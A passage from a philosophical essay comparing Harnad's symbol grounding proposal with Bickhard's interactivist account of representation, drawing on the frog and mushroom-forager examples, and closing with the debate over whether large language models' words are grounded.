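That example would not be a problem for Bickhard, because he denies that the connection supplies content in either case. The same signals reach the brain whether they come from a chair or from a program. If content came from the signals alone, the brain would have the same content in both situations, as Dyer thinks. Bickhard concludes that the signals alone give the brain no content.

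Dyer's other reply makes it harder to argue that transduction is special. Harnad had stressed that much of the brain consists of layers of transducers. Dyer pointed out that computers do too, since every circuit element converts energy and passes the result to other elements that do the same. Harnad called this true but irrelevant. A computer must have some physical form, he argued, but the details don't matter to the program, whereas they matter a great deal to a furnace or an eye. This is a fair distinction between programs and sensors, but it doesn't explain why a sensor should represent anything, since a furnace's physical details matter too and a furnace doesn't represent anything.

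Boyle (1993), in *Transduction and Degree of Grounding*, agreed with most of Harnad's proposal but came much closer to Bickhard's view. He wrote that transduction is a physical process which "does not speak to the issue of representation". He imagined a digital computer with a camera attached. The camera's bitmaps are not arbitrary marks like the word "horse", because their shape depends on the shape of the thing in front of the lens. The system would be as immune to Searle's argument as Harnad's robot, and Boyle saw no reason in principle why it couldn't pass the Total Turing Test if motors were added. Yet he thought there was no more reason to credit it with a mind than the Chinese room.

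Boyle argued that the shape of a bitmap makes no difference to what happens next. In a digital computer, a symbol triggers a rule by matching the pattern in the rule's first half. An engineer could replace every horse-shaped bitmap with a random string, change the rules to match, and get the same behaviour, so the connection with real horses ends at the camera. Boyle wanted symbols that are grounded "all the way through", so that their shape affects what they do. He found a hint of this in Harnad's suggestion that a system might compare two objects by superimposing its analog copies of them.

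Harnad answered that a robot that could pass the Total Turing Test was good enough for him, and that only experiment could show how much of its processing would be analog. He thought that grounding, like passing a total test, doesn't come in degrees. He also dismissed Boyle's mechanism as "speculative neurophysiology", the phrase Searle had used about Harnad's proposal in the same debate. He defended his robot by what it could do, and didn't explain how transduction could make the difference between Boyle's two machines, both of which have it.

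### What the frog would have to know

Boyle's remedy would not satisfy Bickhard, because a symbol shaped like a horse still only corresponds to a horse. Bickhard's 1993 paper lists Harnad's analog representations as another case of mistaking correspondence for representation. Bickhard argues that changing the correspondence from digital to analog gives the system no information about whether the correspondence exists or what it is with. Someone who can look at both a photograph and a horse can see the resemblance, but the system has access only to its own internal state.

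This general argument underlies the sunburn and photocell examples, and is also why Bickhard denies that the frog gets any content from the link between its retina and passing flies. He does not object to a biologist using that link to explain how the frog gets fed, and he calls such an explanation a functional analysis.

The activity in the frog's retina corresponds to many things besides flies. It varies with the light, the surface that reflected the light, the behaviour of electrons in that surface, and quantum events in the retina's own cells. If correspondence were enough for representation, the frog would represent all of them. Bickhard argues that an observer can pick out the fly as the correspondence that matters for the frog's survival, but that this doesn't make it a representation for the frog. He adds that picking one out would be enough only if all the correspondences were already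 representations.

Several philosophers would deny that last step. Fred Dretske, Fodor and Ruth Millikan have each tried to say what makes a correspondence a representation, and none of them requires the animal to know about the correspondence. For Dretske, a state that indicates something comes to represent it when, through learning, the state comes to control behaviour because of what it indicates. Millikan appeals to evolution. On her account, the frog's retinal activity represents food because the tongue-flicks it caused helped the frog's ancestors survive only when food was there. On theories like these, the right history turns a correspondence into a representation, rather than selecting among representations that already exist.

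Fodor's proposal relies on a pattern of dependence. Suppose that cows usually trigger a certain state in someone, but that horses sometimes trigger it on dark nights. We want to say that the state means "cow" and that the horses cause mistakes, but we need a reason why it doesn't mean "cow or horse". Fodor answers that horses trigger the state only because cows do, while cows would trigger it even if horses never did.

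Bickhard gives a good counterexample. A control molecule fits a receptor on a cell's surface and sets off a process inside. A poison that partly mimics the molecule can set off the same process, but only because the molecule does. The dependence runs one way, as it does with the cows and horses, yet nothing in the cell represents anything. Fodor could restrict his rule to states that are already representations, but then it would explain only how they can be mistaken, not how they came to represent anything.

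The counterexample doesn't apply to Millikan, and Bickhard's answer to accounts based on evolution, that they are still given from an observer's point of view, is weaker. An observer can discover a fact without creating it. The function of hearts was to pump blood long before anyone studied them, and if Millikan is right, the frog's state was about food before there were any biologists. Bickhard also can't insist that every representation must come with a further representation of what it corresponds to. The further representation would need another, and so on without end, so no theory, including his own, could meet the demand.

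Bickhard has a better case if he asks what the content does for the frog. Frogs will snap at a small dark pellet as readily as at a fly. On Millikan's theory, the frog has then made a mistake, because no food was there, but it may have no way of finding out. Bickhard wants an account of error that could make a difference to the frog itself. That is reasonable, but the 1993 paper doesn't show that content requires it. Bickhard defines content as the system's *knowledge* of what a representation is supposed to represent, and anyone who accepts that definition has already rejected Dretske's and Millikan's theories.

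Harnad can't use these theories to defend his claim, because he can't accept them as an account of meaning. They imply that a robot with the right causal links and the right history of learning would have states with content, whether or not it knew about the links. But Harnad told Searle that only minds have meaningful states, and that their meaningfulness comes entirely from what it is like to have them. If Dretske or Millikan is right, a robot could have such states without any experience, and Harnad would say that its symbols still had no meaning of their own.

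## Whether grounding a symbol gives it meaning

Bickhard and Terveen argue that Harnad uses the phrase "symbol grounding problem" for two different problems. The first is that every symbol is defined only by other symbols, in an endless regress. The second, the empty symbol problem, is that the symbols mean nothing to the system itself.

In the abstract of his 1990 paper, Harnad asked both how a system's symbols could have an interpretation of their own and how their meanings could be grounded in anything except more meaningless symbols. He then compared "the problem", in the singular, to learning Chinese from a Chinese dictionary. The comparison suits both questions, because the learner can keep looking up definitions forever without finding out what any of them means.

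But you could solve one problem without solving the other. Suppose the publisher replaced some definitions with small lights that each come on when a certain kind of animal is nearby. A learner who followed a chain of characters to one of these lights would have nothing more to look up, so the regress would stop. A person who could also see the animals might work out what the light was for, but a machine that had just the dictionary and its lights would learn only that a certain character goes with a certain light.

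Harnad's sensor outputs are like these lights, and Bickhard and Terveen argue that they present him with a dilemma. If the problem is the regress, sensor outputs escape it because they don't depend on definitions, but they may still have no meaning. If the problem is the empty symbol problem, sensor outputs face it as much as words do, so attaching a word to a sensor output attaches one empty item to another.

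Harnad would agree that sensor outputs have no meaning. In *Symbol Grounding is an Empirical Problem* (1993), he wrote that it is a mistake to assign semantics to a feature detector. He expects meaning, if it comes at all, only when names combine into propositions, so he needs to explain how combining meaningless names can produce a meaningful proposition.

Harnad's zebra example doesn't show how combining symbols that have no meaning could produce one that does. If "horse" and "stripes" are only responses to sensory patterns, "zebra" is only a response to both patterns at once. In general, though, a whole can have properties that its parts lack. Water is wet, although a single molecule isn't, and Bickhard himself insists that representation must have come from things that were not representations.

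In an ordinary symbol system, only the rules limit how symbols combine. Harnad says that in a grounded system, the shapes of the sensory patterns would limit this too, and he allows that such a system might no longer count as a formal symbol system. He reasonably says that the crucial question about such a mechanism is how the senses would keep influencing the combinations, but he doesn't answer it.

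Harnad's example is a robot that produces the sentence "the cat is on the mat". If it can pass the Total Turing Test, it also deals with the cat and the mat in ways that fit the sentence, and it picks out cats whether or not anyone interprets its words. This is an advance on a dictionary, which does nothing without a reader. Yet Harnad admits that calling the robot's sentence meaningful is "still just interpretation", although the robot's behaviour limits which interpretations fit. He thereby concedes most of what Bickhard and Terveen say about the empty symbol problem.

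### Mushrooms and toadstools

In the same paper, Harnad imagines a world that contains nothing but mushrooms, where people live by finding and eating them. There are two varieties, one edible and one poisonous, and they look so similar that at first you can't tell them apart. The poison is mild enough that a small taste only makes you a little sick. After some bad meals, you start calling the edible ones "mushrooms" and the poisonous ones "toadstools", and you try to avoid the toadstools.

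You can go wrong by eating a toadstool and getting sick, or by going hungry while a friend eats what you rejected. These consequences train the networks in your head until they find features that tell the varieties apart. The features are provisional. If you use up your territory and move on, they may mislead you, and your networks will have to revise them.

Harnad uses the mushroom example to answer a standard objection to theories that explain concepts by correlation. The objection is that if a state in your head merely correlates with certain things, it's hard to see how it could ever be wrong about them. He thinks this confuses what mushrooms "really" are with how people sort and name things. In his view, psychology has to explain only the second. In everyday terms, a forager makes a mistake by eating a toadstool or by passing up an edible mushroom.

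For Harnad, the forager ends up with a category that grounds a word. The features the networks have found now connect "toadstool" to toadstools, and the forager can use the word in sentences about where toadstools grow or what they do to you. For Bickhard and Terveen, the forager learns which situations allow successful eating. An animal with no language could learn the same thing, so the name is optional.

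The example suits their account better than Harnad's. The forager learns which mushrooms are poisonous only by eating them, not by looking at them, and if nobody ate mushrooms there would be no reason to call any way of sorting them a mistake. Harnad's example also differs from the networks that Bickhard criticises, in which training produces correspondences that only a user or observer knows about. The forager learns of its mistakes by getting sick or going hungry, rather than from an outsider who knows the right answers.

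Harnad's account has a clear advantage in explaining how a category can serve different purposes. Someone who can identify toadstools can use the category for things other than eating, such as poisoning rats or painting a picture of a toadstool. It's hard to see how a forager who has learned only "don't eat here" could do the same.

Bickhard offers an answer in his later book *The Whole Person*. As Lundh (2025) explains in *Book review*, one possible interaction can lead to others, so that indications form branching webs. If a frog moves slightly to the left, new flies may come within reach of its tongue, and catching one makes eating possible. A toadstool could likewise have a place in a web that includes picking it, carrying it home and leaving it out for the rats. This is a plausible start, but to match Harnad's category, the web would have to form unified knowledge of one kind of thing,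 and the frog example, with its few options, doesn't show how that happens.

### How an indication can be wrong

Bickhard described the basic mechanism in *How to Build a Machine with Emergent Representational Content*, which he lists in *Publications Chronologically* under 1991, four years before the book with Terveen. His version is abstract, with numbered goals and strategies. Applied to the forager, it goes like this:

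1. The forager interacts with a mushroom, perhaps by pressing it and sniffing it. How the interaction ends depends partly on the forager and partly on the mushroom. Suppose it leaves the forager in one of two internal states, A or B.
2. The final state separates mushrooms that lead to A from mushrooms that lead to B. Bickhard calls this differentiation. It puts the forager in touch with a difference in the world, but it has no content yet. Nothing in state A tells the forager what kind of mushroom produced it.
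3. The forager also has a goal, such as ending its hunger. While this goal is active, state A leads it to eat the mushroom, and state B leads it to throw the mushroom away and keep looking.
4. State A therefore indicates that eating will work here. Bickhard calls this an implicit predication, meaning that the forager treats the situation as having a certain property without having to put that into words. Situations of type A are supposed to be situations suited to eating.
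5. The forager eats. If it gets sick or stays hungry, it has failed to reach its goal, and the indication was wrong.

Content first appears in the fourth step. It comes from what state A indicates the forager can do, not from the state's correspondence with anything outside.

In the last step, Bickhard requires that the system itself be able to detect when an indication is wrong, because if only an observer can tell that a state is wrong, the meaning may belong only to the observer.

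In *Action Guidance is not Enough, Representations need Correspondence too*, Paweł Gładziejewski (2016) reconstructs Bickhard's argument that correspondence theories can't meet this requirement. To check whether a representation corresponds to something, an animal would need another representation of that correspondence, then a third to check the second, and so on. Bickhard's forager avoids this regress because it only has to register whether it has reached its goal, without comparing state A with the mushroom.

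A system that detects a failure may need further trials to find the cause. A forager who gets sick may have eaten a toadstool, or may have eaten a good mushroom and drunk bad water. The signal that the goal has been reached can also be wrong, as when a filling meal with no nutritional value ends the hunger. So a system can detect some of its errors without having a reliable way to find them all.

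Bickhard can account for a deadly mushroom, which seems a harder case because a forager that eats one dies before it can detect its error. He requires only that the error be "potentially detectable", and the forager has a goal and a way of registering failure. Harnad avoided this case by making the poison mild.

Bickhard must also explain the goal without assuming that the forager already represents it, or his account would be circular. He says that content emerges from an organisation that need not itself be representational. A goal in this sense could be just a mechanism that keeps the forager searching until its blood sugar rises. This avoids the circularity but makes the requirements for content very modest. An engineer could meet them with a machine that ends a test in state A or B, picks one of two routines and switches to the other if the first fails. Bickhard accepted this in 1991,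 when he wrote that the principles were easy to implement in theory, though interesting cases would be complex. His later requirement that the system help to keep itself in existence would exclude most such machines.

### Meaning and feeling

Harnad's forager is a person who feels sick after eating a toadstool, whereas the machine with two routines could register failure without feeling anything. Harnad considers this difference more important than anything in Bickhard's scheme.

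Harnad's 1993 paper answered other critics, including the cognitive scientists Morten Christiansen and Nick Chater, but his reply also bears on the charge of ambiguity. He wrote that he had always been careful not to say or imply that grounding equals meaning. He added that nobody could prove that grounding was either necessary or sufficient for meaning, and that he was "merely betting" that a robot with all our abilities would have a mind. His 2003 encyclopedia entry, *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, connected the problem of meaning with the problem of consciousness, which fits his earlier statement to Searle that meaning depends on what it is like to have a thought.

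On this view, meaning requires both grounding and feeling, and Harnad claims to explain only the grounding. That is a good answer to the charge that he claimed to have explained meaning, but his 1990 abstract remains ambiguous, because in it he asked how interpretation could be intrinsic to the system. The view also leaves him without an account of content. He can partly explain why the forager's word is about toadstools by describing the abilities that connect it with them, but for the rest he has to appeal to consciousness, which he doesn't explain.

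It is also not obvious that meaning requires feeling. Someone in a dreamless sleep still believes that toadstools are poisonous, and the belief is still about toadstools. Harnad could say that it counts as a belief only because the sleeper can wake up and consciously think it. But then a state can have content while feeling like nothing, and we need an explanation of what that content consists in, which Bickhard is at least trying to give.

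Bickhard has much less to say about feeling. Lundh, a psychologist who admires *The Whole Person*, complains of its "relative silence" about sentience, the capacity for experiences such as pain, hunger and taste. Bickhard describes experiencing as a flow of anticipations about what could happen next. In his account, we construct qualia, the felt qualities of experience, when we reflect on that flow. They are implicit in the original experience only in the sense that reflection could bring them out.

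Lundh thinks Bickhard's account seems to imply that only animals capable of reflection have feelings. That would be surprising, because a common hypothesis ties sentience to the ability to learn, which many more animals have. A mouse with a broken leg presumably feels pain without reflecting on it. Bickhard could reply that the mouse does have the experience, and needs reflection only to grasp that the experience has a certain quality. Even so, calling pain a kind of anticipation leaves out most of what people want explained.

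This omission damages Bickhard's account of content only if Harnad is right that content depends on feeling. If Harnad is wrong, Bickhard can have a good theory of what makes a state be about toadstools even if he explains poorly what being poisoned by them feels like.

### Whether guiding action is enough

Gładziejewski criticizes interactivism without mentioning feeling. He groups it with other theories on which a state is a representation because it guides action. He accepts that representations guide action, but denies that this is what makes them representations. Similarly, he argues, cars let people travel long distances, but that isn't what makes them cars, since other things do it too.

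Gładziejewski relies on the philosopher William Ramsey's job description challenge, which requires anyone who calls an internal state a representation to show that it does something recognisably like representing. State A in the forager illustrates the problem. It starts the eating routine, but a switch could do that, and saying that a light switch represents the possibility of light adds nothing. Gładziejewski argues that theories like Bickhard's count too many such states as representations. He proposes that a representation must both guide action and correspond to what it represents. A street map does both, because we use it to choose a route and its lines match the layout of the streets.

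Oguz and Bickhard (2018) replied in *Representing is something that we do, not a structure that we "use"*. The title rejects the comparison with a map. A map is a separate object that someone has to read, and an inner map would need an inner reader. Lundh quotes Bickhard making the same point in 2025, that "we do not have or perceive mental representations". In Bickhard's view, we engage in representing, and the content is already part of the anticipation, because an animal can't anticipate that eating will work without presupposing the conditions in which it would.

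This is a good reason to reject inner maps that need readers, but Gładziejewski's challenge doesn't depend on such maps. We can ask what makes an activity a case of representing, just as we can ask what makes a structure a representation. Bickhard's best answer, from 1991, is that the forager can find out that its indication was wrong, whereas a light switch has no goal and can't find out anything.

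Adding correspondence wouldn't obviously help. Bickhard already accepts that state A corresponds to something, and that eating succeeds only because A usually occurs with edible mushrooms. This correspondence explains why the forager's indications are reliable. But if the forager moves to a territory where A usually occurs with toadstools, it still represents what it finds there as good to eat. It is wrong because it represents the situation that way, so the content can't depend on the current correspondence. Gładziejewski would have to appeal to the correspondence in the old territory, or to another kind of match, such as the one between a map and a city.

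### Grounding in language models

The same ambiguity has reappeared in the debate about large language models, which learn from vast amounts of writing to predict the next piece of a text. In *Vector Grounding?*, Harnad answers a correspondent who thinks these models get their grounding indirectly from human experience, much as blind people learn about colour from what sighted people tell them.

Harnad agrees that most words can get their grounding from other words. He and his colleagues found that about 1,000 grounded words would be enough to define the rest of a dictionary. But those 1,000 words need a direct connection with things, which he describes as the ability to recognise and handle what the words refer to. A blind person has this connection through touch and the other senses, and uses it to understand descriptions of things that only others can see. A language model that has only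 text doesn't have it for any word. Harnad thinks a language model built into an autonomous robot "would have a shot at it", provided the robot's abilities came close to ours.

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that a model's internal states can refer to things in the world even if the model has no body or senses. They set aside several other uses of "grounding". Like Millikan, they look at what a state was selected to do. Fine-tuning a model to give factual answers can favour internal states that track the facts themselves and not only which words tend to follow which. They think that learning to predict text may sometimes have the same effect in limited domains, even without fine-tuning. Such states would have a meaning that doesn't depend on a human interpreter.

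Harnad replied to an earlier version, which relied on fine-tuning, that the required link between words and things is simply the ability to recognise and handle the things. This restates his position without showing what is wrong with the one he was answering. He also wrote that he doesn't really know what "intrinsic meaning" means, although in 1990 he had asked how a system's interpretation could be intrinsic to it. He now wants to know whether the words mean anything to the model.

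Coelho Mollo and Millière say their argument doesn't show that models understand language, know what they mean or have any conception of truth. So a model's word "toadstool" could refer to toadstools, as they argue, and still mean nothing to the model, as Harnad says.
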